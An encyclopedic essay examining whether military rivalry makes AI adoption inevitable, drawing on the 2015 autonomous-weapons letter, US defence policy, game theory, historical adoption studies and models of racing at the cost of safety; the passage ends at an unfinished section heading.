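# Whether military and surveillance pressures make AI adoption inevitable and leave cautious actors behind

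## The argument that AI adoption is inevitable

Armed forces, police and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intercepted messages, guide drones, propose targets, recognise faces and defend networks. Since at least the mid-2010s, people have disagreed about how far this use should go. Many officials, executives and scholars believe that governments and firms have little choice but to adopt AI, because their rivals will use it and anyone who declines will lose to them. Some people who accept much of this reasoning conclude that the world needs a treaty, while others conclude that their own side should hurry.

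The argument has four premises:

1. AI gives those who use it a real advantage over those who do not.
2. Some rivals will take that advantage.
3. An actor that holds back suffers a loss so large that it must either follow or give way to those who went ahead.
4. No agreement can hold all sides back.

The conclusion is that adoption is inevitable and that cautious actors fall behind. A cautious actor is a state, agency or firm that delays, limits or refuses a use of AI for reasons of safety, law or ethics. Theorists of international politics call the two outcomes in the third premise emulation, when states copy successful rivals, and selection, when less competitive states lose and drop out.

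### What the conclusion claims

Development means building an AI system, and adoption, or deployment, means putting it to operational use. The two often move at different speeds. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, described military adoption as a series of stages, from research through prototyping and testing to fielding, and noted that a military can move slowly through one stage and rush another. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, yet took 25 years to get from initial concept to first operational deployment. An army can also fund AI research that it never fields, or field a commercial model that it did not help build. Even if laboratories could not stop developing AI, it would therefore not follow that commanders must let it fire a weapon.

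"Inevitable" can also mean two things. Weak inevitability means that some major actor will adopt AI. Strong inevitability means that every major actor must adopt it, soon and without significant limits. The first two premises are enough for the weak claim. The strong claim needs all four, and the third must hold for every major actor and every important use. The strong claim, but not the weak one, would be false if a single great power kept a human in its firing decisions for many years without suffering seriously for it, or if a treaty kept one valuable class of AI weapon out of service.

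### Who has made the argument

An early and much-quoted version of the argument came from AI and robotics researchers who wanted to prevent an arms race. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), issued that July, concerned weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The signatories wrote that if any major military power pushed ahead with developing such weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". They reasoned that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, do not need expensive and scarce materials, so every significant military could mass-produce them, and in time they would reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. A copy from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk among more than 20,000 signatories.

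The letter's prediction holds only if someone moves first, which the signatories thought governments could still prevent. They rejected the fourth premise outright, citing the agreements on chemical and biological weapons, nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

Six years later, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence used similar reasoning to reach the opposite policy. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. The commission's *Final Report* of 2021 called it "an invitation to disaster" to defend without AI against adversaries who have it and operate at machine speed. The commissioners argued that human operators could not keep up with AI-enabled cyber attacks, drone swarms or missile attacks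 without help from machines. They warned that American forces could lose their military-technical advantage within a decade if they did not adopt AI faster.

The commissioners judged a global prohibition of AI-enabled and autonomous weapons "neither feasible nor currently in the interests of the United States". Only the judgement about feasibility belongs in an argument about inevitability. The judgement about interests is a preference, though a ban becomes less feasible when a leading power holds it. The same difficulty arose in Geneva in November 2026, when about 100 states backed binding rules on autonomous weapons and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

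The commissioners did not hold the strong view, however. They wanted the United States to affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. They also wanted international standards for testing and using autonomous weapons. And they thought that if AI systems routinely did not work as designed, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them and Congress would not pay for them.

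Just Security's *Is AI the Right Sword for Democracy?* objects directly to their best-known claim, that a military needs AI to face AI. It lists other ways to beat an adversary's AI: destroy the networks that carry its data, use tactics that its training data did not cover, or fool its cameras with camouflage. According to the article, Russia's most effective defence against Ukrainian drones was radio jamming, not a drone fleet of its own. This is a good objection to jumping from "doing nothing would be costly" to "we must field the same thing". It is limited, though, because jamming works on drones that depend on a signal, which gives the attacker a reason to build drones that don't need one.

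The most forceful recent statement of this argument is an order that Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, sent to senior commanders on 9 January 2026. It set out an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Hegseth told commanders to build an "AI-first" force and to treat military AI as a race for the foreseeable future, in which "speed wins". He also told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a system's behaviour matches what its operators intend. The memorandum sets a target of fielding the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not in statute. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*,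 Hegseth listed testing and evaluation among the barriers that his department would now treat as operational risks. The commissioners of 2021 had wanted more testing, arguing that nobody would trust the systems without it.

Hegseth's orders to adopt AI everywhere, at once and with few limits come close to the strong claim, at least for one country. But most of the memorandum deals with obstacles inside the Pentagon, such as slow certification, closed databases and old contracts. Its premise is that a large military will adopt AI slowly unless somebody forces it to move faster, which fits poorly with the idea that rivalry forces adoption. Later in 2026 Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, described the military as still quite conservative in its use of AI for fighting, according to the Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. He said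 that intelligence reports, satellite imagery and other human-led work counted for more than AI in developing targets. Michael had reasons to play the technology down, since the Pentagon had not yet released its findings on a strike in Iran that killed more than 100 people at a girls' school, and planners of that strike had used an AI targeting system.

### Three ways of falling behind

People who warn of falling behind may mean any of three losses. A state can lose a war, or lose influence because other states no longer believe it would win one. A company can lose customers or contracts. Either can lose its say over the rules if those who use a technology end up writing its standards.

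The prospect of military loss makes the argument urgent. Michael said the drone war between Russia and Ukraine had caught the United States "flat-footed". He put the American stockpile at about 500,000 drones, up from the roughly 1,000 the country made under the previous administration. Ukraine estimates that it will build eight to ten million in 2026. By that count the United States is far behind, though the figures cover drones in general and do not show how much AI they use. The United States could also start catching up late because it was not under attack. The same delay might have been fatal for Ukraine. The third premise, as usually stated, omits that a late adopter's losses depend on whether it must fight before it can catch up.

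A supplier that forbids some lawful military applications of its models risks losing the Pentagon as a customer, because Hegseth's memorandum directs the department to use models free from usage policies that may limit such applications. The department's AI plans also exclude Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, after the department labelled the company a national security threat earlier in 2026. Michael said that giving up Anthropic's models had not been hard, and the department still uses models from Google and OpenAI, as well as Elon Musk's Grok. When substitutes are so readily available, one firm's absence costs that firm revenue but barely slows the buyer. This is good evidence for weak inevitability, but it does not bear on whether a state that chose to buy less AI would be worse defended.

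The loss of a say over rules is the hardest to assess. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged the United States both to field AI and to lead a coalition that would shape international norms and technical standards. A country with working systems brings experience to such a negotiation, and rules that exclude it will achieve little. But states without the systems can still propose rules, and can block them where decisions need consensus. A cautious state might therefore lose relative military power but still take part in setting the rules.

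### Two states and their air defences

The third and fourth premises concern how rivals respond to one another. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a compact way to test them. In a simple example, two hostile neighbours, State A and State B, must each decide whether their air defence batteries may fire without human approval. This resembles a real choice. Scharre noted that militaries already automate the immediate defence of ships, bases and vehicles against rockets and missiles, and that extending machine control to wider areas of war would be a significant step. Automatic fire can stop a salvo that arrives too fast for a human operator, but it can also bring down an airliner or turn a false alarm into a battle.

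The numbers in the tables are invented for illustration. Higher is better, and the first number in each pair is State A's result.

Table 1. The prisoner's dilemma

| | B requires human approval | B allows automatic fire |
|---|---|---|
| **A requires human approval** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A allows automatic fire** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose state B keeps its human operators. State A gets 3 if it does the same and 5 if it automates, because its defences then outperform B's. If B automates, A gets 0 if it holds back and 1 if it automates too. Automating is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs, so both automate and each gets 1, although both would have preferred the 3 from mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is a simple version of the inevitability argument. The gap between 5 and 3 is the advantage from AI, and the gap between 1 and 0 is the penalty for holding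 back. An unenforced promise of restraint does not help, because each state gains by breaking it.

With the other payoffs unchanged, a state that automates alone might get 2 instead of 5. This could happen because automatic batteries shoot down friendly aircraft, or because the rival would match the move within weeks, leaving only the added danger of accidents.

Table 2. The assurance game

| | B requires human approval | B allows automatic fire |
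|---|---|---|
| **A requires human approval** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A allows automatic fire** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its operators, A now does better to keep its own, which gives it 3 rather than 2. Mutual restraint is now stable, since neither state gains by abandoning it alone. Mutual automation is stable too, because a state whose rival automates gets 1 by automating and 0 by holding back. In this assurance game, also called a stag hunt, the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will hold back. Restraint is then worth 3*p* to A on average, and automating is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. If automating alone were worth only 1, *p* would need to be above one third; if it were worth 2.5, *p* would need to be above two-thirds.

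The result is different again if the 5 in Table 1 stays as it was and the payoff for a state that holds back alone rises from 0 to 2, perhaps because jamming and hardened shelters protect it fairly well. Restraint by both is still unstable, because each state would like to be the only one to automate. But a state whose rival has automated now prefers to hold back, since that gives it 2 and automating too would give it 1. One state adopts and the other does not, as in the game of chicken, so only weak inevitability is true.

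Both tables describe a single choice, but real neighbours face each other year after year. Suppose that the states play Table 1 repeatedly and that each threatens to automate for good if the other ever does. A state that breaks the arrangement gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, while a state that keeps it gets 3 in every round. Restraint is then rational for any state that values the next round at least half as much as the present one. The threat works only if violations are detected, which may be difficult in the air defence case because a battery that waits for an operator may look exactly like one that does not. The fourth premise therefore depends largely on verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement.

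Researchers disagree about which of these games describes AI. The answer depends largely on how much a side gains from being the only adopter, and neither side may know that in advance.

### The security dilemma

Fear can drive two states away from restraint even when both would prefer it. Many of the steps that one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis described it in 1978, and Scharre applied it to military AI. Suppose that neither A nor B wants a war, and A automates its air defences purely for protection. B's missiles are now less likely to get through if B ever has to retaliate. B's leaders cannot tell whether A only wants to defend itself or plans to attack and then block their response, so they prepare larger missile salvos and automate in turn. A then has less time to react than before.

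Charles Glaser, another political scientist whom Scharre discusses, observed that making a rival less secure may strengthen deterrence, and that arming can be rational even when the rival will arm in response. Arming does harm when the response leaves both states worse off than before. Work raised the AI version of this problem in 2016, while he was still deputy secretary of defence, when he asked how the United States would respond if competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster than humans, "even if they're bad".

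Scharre preferred this account to the idea of an "AI arms race". Scholars generally reserve the term "arms race" for abnormally fast growth in military spending or forces. One standard definition requires growth above 10 per cent a year, compared with a historical norm of 4 to 5 per cent. Scharre cited an estimate that put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development in 2020 at 5 billion dollars, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. The estimate is old, but his reasoning does not depend on it. A race in the looser sense needs no surge in spending. Each side speeds up because it expects the other to and because falling behind would harm it, and it can do so by skipping tests and shortening decision times.

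He also advised governments to stop claiming that an arms race was under way, because the claim might lead others to take shortcuts on safety. The two tables show that this advice matters in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where automating is the better choice whatever the rival does. In the assurance game, a state that hears its rival call speed decisive will lower its estimate of *p*, and may automate for that reason alone. Reassurance can raise that estimate. In November 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reported the US treasury secretary's account of such an understanding between the American and Chinese presidents. A statement like this doesn't change the payoffs, but it can make restraint the better choice if each government believes the other means it.

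## How rivalry between states drives the adoption of technology

The air defence example involves two states and one decision, but claims about inevitability usually cover many states and long periods. They draw on a general theory of international politics, best known in the form the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave it in 1979. In his account, no authority stands above states to protect them from one another, so each has to protect itself. When one state finds a better way to arm or to produce, its rivals must copy it or suffer. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad credit Waltz with the idea that this "evolutionary pressure" forces states to keep raising their productivity and military strength.

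Stalin said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up: "Either we do it, or we shall go under." Waltz's theory explains why a leader might think this way. But the strong claim that adoption is inevitable also depends on how strong the pressure is, how soon it acts and whether it applies to every useful technology, which the theory leaves open.

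### Dafoe's theory of military and economic competition

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly used the phrase to dismiss others' arguments, but Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, thought the view was partly right. His 2015 article, *On Technological Determinism*, proposed a mechanism for it, which he called military–economic adaptationism.

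Societies use different technologies, and organise themselves around them in different ways, for reasons that may have nothing to do with power. When one society finds a way of using a technology that lets it outproduce or defeat its neighbours, they come under pressure to copy it. Those that refuse lose resources to those that accept. Eventually, the surviving societies resemble one another in whatever brings wealth and military strength, though they may still differ in art or religion.

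In a February 2025 podcast interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Dafoe agreed with an old saying that technology opens a door but forces nobody through it, and added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". He described this competition as a set of layers. In his account, a small group can build almost anything it likes, but it needs money to spread its invention widely, so it has to survive economic competition. Over a long enough period it will also face military competition. He put the natural environment above both, since a society that wins its wars can still ruin the land that feeds it.

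The theory can hold even if wars are rare. Dafoe thinks that societies can anticipate a war they would lose and reform to avoid it, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel so that they don't have to learn from crashes. He calls this vicarious selection, a term he borrowed from a historian of aviation.

Dafoe also said the theory has limits, most importantly that it works best for large populations over long periods. Military competition is always present across centuries, but it rarely affects any one town or ministry. The competition must also be strong. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and that fear of invasion hardly affects its housing policy. Dafoe accepted that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, but thought it still mattered, partly because a warning about losing ground to an adversary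 can influence domestic politics in almost any country.

### Two centuries of technology adoption

Helen Milner, a political scientist at Princeton, and Sondre Solstad, a data journalist at *The Economist*, tested whether rivalry between states speeds the adoption of technology. New technology nearly always hurts somebody, and the losers lobby against it. One earlier estimate they cite attributes half of the observed variation in the spread of technology to such lobbying. To explain why technologies still spread in waves that reach many countries at once, Milner and Solstad proposed that foreign danger gives leaders a reason to overrule the opposition at home.

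If rivalry mainly puts pressure on leaders, who must then push their own institutions, we should expect the slowness that Hegseth wanted to overcome at the Pentagon. Adoption would depend on how hard leaders push and who resists them.

In the paper's formal model, a government chooses how far to support a new technology, from 0 (blocking it) to 1. Firms that profit from the old technology reward the government for blocking the new one, and consumers reward it for letting the new one in. With probability *p*, the country then gets into a dispute with another state, whose strength the model draws at random between −γ and γ. If one side is much stronger, the weaker side backs down. If the two are close in strength, both escalate, and better technology raises the chance of winning. A government that backs down or loses is worse off, and so are its firms and consumers.

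In Milner and Solstad's model, the security value of a small increase in technology is proportional to *p*/γ, which they treat as the competitiveness of the international system. When γ is small, states are close in strength, and a modest improvement can often decide whether a country has to back down. Governments then support new technology more, and firms resist it less because they too would suffer from a foreign defeat. The model assumes that technology improves a country's odds, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular technology does.

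To test the model, Milner and Solstad gathered data on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. Each of the more than 90,000 observations is the change in one technology's units per head in one country in one year. They dropped a technology once its leading user began to abandon it, so that a country did not count as a laggard for sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived.

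They measured competition by how unevenly states share power. For each state they took its average share of the world total of six resources: population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. If *q*ᵢ is the share of state *i* and *n* is the number of states, then

concentration = √[(Σ*q*ᵢ² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

The result is 0 when all states are equal and 1 when one state has everything. For three states with shares of 80, 10 and 10 per cent, it is 0.7. The real figure moved between 0.22 and 0.42 over the two centuries. Low concentration means many states of similar strength, and the paper shows that such periods had more wars, military disputes and military spending.

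Countries adopted technology faster in those periods. A one-standard-deviation fall in concentration, from 0.28 to 0.24, raised the expected growth in units per head by about 31 per cent, from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year. That is a large effect for a single feature of world politics, though it shortens the time a country's stock of a technology takes to double by only about four years, from about 16 to a little over 12.

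Causation could run the other way, since new technology changes which states are strong. Milner and Solstad therefore used Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series help predict another after accounting for the second series' own past. Past concentration helped predict adoption, but not the reverse. They acknowledge that this shows an order in time, which doesn't by itself prove cause and effect. The relationship also held when they recalculated concentration without steel and energy, and without each country's own resources.

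If fear of rivals drives adoption, the effect should be weaker for technologies that are of little use in a conflict. In one check, removing televisions and cash machines from the data made the relationship between rivalry and adoption about 20 per cent stronger. This gives the theory some support, although the check covers only two technologies, both from the later part of the period.

Concentration alone accounted for about 40 per cent of the year-to-year variation in the worldwide pace of adoption. For particular technologies in particular countries, however, a model that also included war, civil war, political regime and the distance to other users accounted for only about 9 per cent. A close fit is unlikely because yearly figures are noisy, but other factors mostly determined whether a given country took up a given technology in a given year. Milner and Solstad state that they do not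 explain why some countries or some technologies moved faster than others.

### Sweden's railways

By 1853, Sweden's parliament had debated and rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years. Private schemes had also failed. Large landowners feared the political effects of industrialisation, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, shortly before parliament met. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications, and the state soon agreed to pay for them. It put a naval engineering colonel in charge of the main lines and had him plan the routes with defence in mind. By the early 1870s, railways took almost 15 per cent of government revenue.

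Swedes had known for years that trains could carry troops, but they acted when defence came to seem more urgent. This is good evidence that rivalry can decide when a state adopts a technology and, with railways, even where it lays the track. But Sweden also held back from a technology of obvious military value for a quarter of a century and then caught up, and nobody invaded it in the meantime. A cautious state may be able to wait for danger to rise before it acts, as long as it can build faster than the danger grows.

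### Weapons before the Industrial Revolution

Most of the twenty technologies were civilian, and the record starts only in 1820. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) studied military technology over almost 10,000 years. They used Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological evidence, to follow 373 societies, from independent villages to empires, in 35 areas of about 100 by 100 kilometres. They recorded which of 46 technologies each society had, such as particular kinds of armour, projectile and fortification, and combined these into one score. They then tested which conditions in one century predicted the score in the next.

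A society's earlier score was by far the best predictor of its later score. The next best predictors were the spread of iron-working and cavalry, the size of the world's population, similarity of language to that of societies with advanced weapons, and closeness to the Silk Routes, the trade routes across Eurasia. Farm yields had a weaker effect that did not hold in every check. Neither the size of a state nor the sophistication of its government made a detectable difference.

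A society's weapons depended more on the world around it than on its own institutions, as the theory would predict. Farming societies threatened by horse archers from the Eurasian steppe took up cavalry and improved their armour and walls. Around 300 CE, the Arabian Peninsula had no large states but adopted many of the weapons used elsewhere in Eurasia as trade drew it closer to Rome and Persia.

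Turchin and colleagues did not measure rivalry directly. A society near the Silk Routes met more enemies, but it also met more traders and craftsmen, and could have learned about new weapons from them without fearing anyone. The researchers also could not separate emulation, in which a society copied a weapon, from selection, in which a better-armed neighbour took it over. And because their observations are a century apart, the data can't show whether a state that waited 30 years was worse off for the delay.

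### Japan's retreat from firearms

Dafoe looked for a society that had deliberately defied military and economic pressure, and chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868. He told 80,000 Hours that the government gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the technology. This lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, showed what his cannon could do to the shore, and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry.

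Historians dispute how far Japan's retreat from firearms went. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) popularised the story that Japan chose to turn away from an advanced weapon. Critics, including the historian David Howell, point out that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them against animals that damaged their crops. Lords also kept guns in their armouries. On this view, the Japanese stopped improving their firearms and rarely fought with them, but never forgot how to make them. Dafoe's claim that the technology was lost is therefore too strong.

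The Japanese case still matters because military use of guns did decline there after lords had adopted them eagerly. The lords took up firearms within decades of their arrival in 1543, while fighting one another for control of the country. Once the Tokugawa had won, they ruled over the other lords and could punish any who rearmed. This fits Waltz's theory well, since rivalry inside Japan had driven adoption and the end of that rivalry removed the reason for it.

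The sea protected Japan from outside rivals. Wiblin suggested that a country on the Asian steppes would never have had such freedom, and Dafoe concluded that Japan could keep to its choice only until Western powers decided to end it. An isolated state can therefore hold off adopting a technology for longer, but its isolation may end for reasons it doesn't control.

Giving up guns may not have caused the humiliation of 1853. Perry's advantage came from steam power and heavy industry, which did not exist when the shoguns restricted firearms. China had kept its guns, and Britain had still defeated it a decade earlier. Japan was vulnerable mainly because it had not industrialised, and more muskets would not have changed that. The case is therefore stronger evidence about the danger of falling behind industrially than about the danger of giving up a single weapon. A state that refuses one military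 use of AI while its industry and laboratories keep up with its rivals is in a very different position from Tokugawa Japan.

### From faster adoption to forced adoption

If rivalry does make countries adopt technology about a third faster, that supports weak inevitability, since somebody will probably adopt a useful technology when many states of similar strength compete. Strong inevitability requires much more, and Milner and Solstad's choice of technologies is one reason for doubt. They followed earlier researchers in picking technologies that many countries had come to use widely. Such a sample can show how rivalry affects the speed at which successful technologies spread, but not that every useful technology will spread, because it leaves out those that states rejected or restricted, such as blinding lasers.

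The data also show how much of a technology exists, but not how it is used. A kilometre of railway counts the same whether it carries grain or soldiers. A similar count of military AI systems would not show whether a person approves each shot, which is very often the issue in disputes over AI in war. Two rivals could both adopt AI quickly, as the theory predicts, and still have a person approve each shot.

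How soon AI will affect military strength is also uncertain. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, studied how electricity changed armed forces and argued that technologies with many uses affect military strength broadly but after a delay. If AI follows that pattern, a state may lose little by spending a few years testing its systems but a great deal by neglecting its skills and industry for decades.

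The penalty for falling behind also varies. From 1830 to 1890 Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their national product per head, while Russia's grew by only 7 per cent, according to figures in an article from CNAS (2021), a defence think tank in Washington. Russia lost the Crimean War during those years but remained a great power. A government has good reason to avoid this kind of relative decline, but it leaves more time to change course than defeat would.

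### Who decides what counts as an advantage

The sociologists and historians known as social constructivists dispute our assumption so far that everyone can recognise an advantage when they see one. They studied how engineers, officials and users made decisions, and found dead ends and competing visions where others had seen a single line of progress. Nobody at the start knew what a bicycle or an aeroplane would end up looking like. They argue that people who say competition left them no choice are often avoiding responsibility for their decisions.

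The objection, as it applies to rivalry, is that politics shapes what counts as an advantage. Swedish politicians saw a railway as a waste of money in one decade and as a fortification in the next, though trains could carry troops all along. Similarly, automatic fire may seem an advantage to a commander who fears a surprise attack and a danger to one who fears an accidental war. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns military historians that they can slip into deterministic explanations without noticing.

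Dafoe replies that the two camps work at different scales. Researchers who study meetings and workshops find people making choices, while those who study centuries find patterns that no one chose. He compares them to scientists studying water. Some correctly see that wind and stones make ripples and waves, but they laugh at a colleague who correctly thinks that the Moon causes the tides.

This is a good defence of the theory as an account of long-run history, but it is much less help to someone using the theory to make a decision about AI this year. Hegseth's 30-day target covers a far shorter period than any in which Dafoe, Milner and Solstad or the Seshat researchers found a pattern. Over so short a period, the useful questions are the ones constructivists ask: who says the system gives an advantage, what those people have tested, and who gains if others believe them.

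The theory also has a difficulty at any scale, because states that reform in anticipation of a war they would lose are acting on beliefs about what wins wars, and those beliefs may be wrong. Dafoe himself noted that societies imitate others out of admiration for their power or wealth, which makes it hard to tell when competition has forced a change. A mistaken belief about a weapon can therefore spread between worried governments until a war tests it. In long periods of peace, widespread adoption is weak evidence that a military technology works.

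## Models and experiments on racing at the cost of safety

Milner and Solstad measured how fast countries adopted new technologies, but not how carefully. Many people who worry about AI competition fear that rivals will skip tests and precautions to save time. Researchers have built mathematical models of this trade-off between speed and safety, and since 2024 they have had people and language models play one of them as a game. Nearly all of this work is about developing AI, so how far it applies to deployment depends on its assumptions.

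### A race that a careless team can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer of them. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, every team suffers a disaster.

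A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If its enmity is 0, the team does not mind who succeeds, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and that the stronger one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth a little less than *s* − Δ to that team, since this is its own chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking does not pay as long as

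*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6, the other team could win with a level just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the other team, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win. With an enmity of 1, the leader's victory is worth nothing to the other team, which would take almost any risk to prevent it. The leader's safety level then falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. If enmity is 0.2 or lower, the same lead allows complete safety.

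In this model, the leader takes risks because of what its rival could do, even though the rival never overtakes it. The formula gives some support both to building a large lead, so that a cautious country can be careful, and equally to improving relations, because halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead.

### More rivals and better information

Armstrong and colleagues found the average risk by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, differences in capability matter more than cutting corners. They solved the model for three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. Putting *μ* = 2 into their formulas gives these results.

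Table 3. Chance of disaster when *μ* = 2

| Teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In every row of the table, the race is more dangerous with more teams. When no one knows any team's capability, this is because a team with a one-in-five chance of winning has less reason to worry about the safety of an AI it will probably never finish. More teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With *μ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

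Information about teams' capabilities also raises the risk. A team that does not know it is weak has no special reason to take more risks, and neither does a leading team that does not know a rival is close behind. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than to know only their own.

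The information in this model is about rivals' capability. Verification also gives rivals information about each other, but an agreement needs information about precautions. The model also has no agreements in it, so its result need not count against verification. Armstrong and colleagues warned that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust an agreement needs.

The model also assumes that every team competes, so it cannot show that rivalry forces anyone to take part. It shows how careless teams become in a race where precautions slow them down and only the first to finish matters.

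### How careless play spreads

In the Armstrong model, teams choose their precautions once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, and in each round a player acts safely or unsafely. Acting safely lowers a player's payoff and limits their speed to 1, while unsafe players move at a higher speed, *s*. The players share a small benefit in every round, in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. A player who is always unsafe has a probability *p* of suffering a setback and losing everything.

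Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate their best choice. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and conditional players start safely and then do whatever their opponent did in the previous round.

The payoffs are easy to calculate if the final prize is so large that nothing else counts. Two safe players finish together and split the prize, and the unit of payoff is what each of them earns per round. Two unsafe players also split the prize but finish *s* times sooner, and each keeps its share with probability 1 − *p*, so each earns *s*(1 − *p*) on average. An unsafe player who faces a safe one takes the whole prize and earns 2*s*(1 − *p*) on average, while the safe player gets nothing.

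Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones when 1 > *s*(1 − *p*), which means

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

For safe play to spread, it must earn more than unsafe play against an opponent who is equally likely to be either. Adding up the payoffs against both kinds of opponent gives 1 + 0 > 2*s*(1 − *p*) + *s*(1 − *p*), which means

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

When the risk of a setback is between these two values, everyone would be better off if all players were safe, but unsafe play spreads anyway. If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast (*s* = 1.5), the values are 0.33 and 0.78, which match the figures in the paper. In the simulations, unsafe players took over when the risk was 0.6, and safe and conditional players took over when it was 0.9. With five players instead of two, the lower limit stays at 0.33 and the upper limit rises to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe player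 who wins.

Both games from the air defence example appear inside this band. At a risk of 0.6, a player earns 1.2 by being unsafe alone, 1 if both are safe, 0.6 if both are unsafe and 0 by being safe alone, which is a prisoner's dilemma. At a risk of 0.7, being unsafe alone earns 0.9, so mutual safety is stable, as in the assurance game. But a player needs to be about 82 per cent sure that the other will be safe before safety is the better choice. The game changes at a risk of 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 0.67. Two people who disagree about which game describes AI may therefore disagree only about how dangerous carelessness is.

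Unsafe play is better for both players when the risk is below 0.33, and Han and colleagues concluded that regulation would do harm in that range. They based that conclusion only on the players' own payoffs. They also tried a version in which one player's setback hurts the other, but it still leaves out bystanders. Mistakes with weapons and surveillance often hurt people who are not among the competitors.

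### Long races

The results change when the race is so long that the benefits of each round outweigh the final prize. If each round's benefit is 4, safety lowers a player's payoff by 1 and nobody monitors the players, mutual safety is better for both when the risk is above 0.5. Players who are always safe can compete with unsafe ones only when the risk is above 0.64, but conditional players can do so above 0.25. Han and colleagues concluded that safety can spread too widely in a long race, and that governments may sometimes need to encourage risk-taking.

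The 0.25 threshold depends on a questionable omission from the paper's payoff formula. A conditional player who meets an unsafe one also plays unsafe from the second round on, but the formula leaves out the conditional player's own risk of a setback. If the formula included that risk, the threshold would be 0.5, and conditional players would compete successfully with unsafe ones exactly where mutual safety is better for both. The warning about too much safety would then no longer follow for conditional players.

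With either threshold, responding in kind protects safety much better in a long race than in a short one. In a short race for a dominant prize, players who respond in kind do no better than players who are always safe, because they have already fallen behind by the time they respond. In a long race, they lose only one round's benefit. Monitoring also matters more in a long race, since an unsafe player who is caught loses that round's benefit.

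### People in the race

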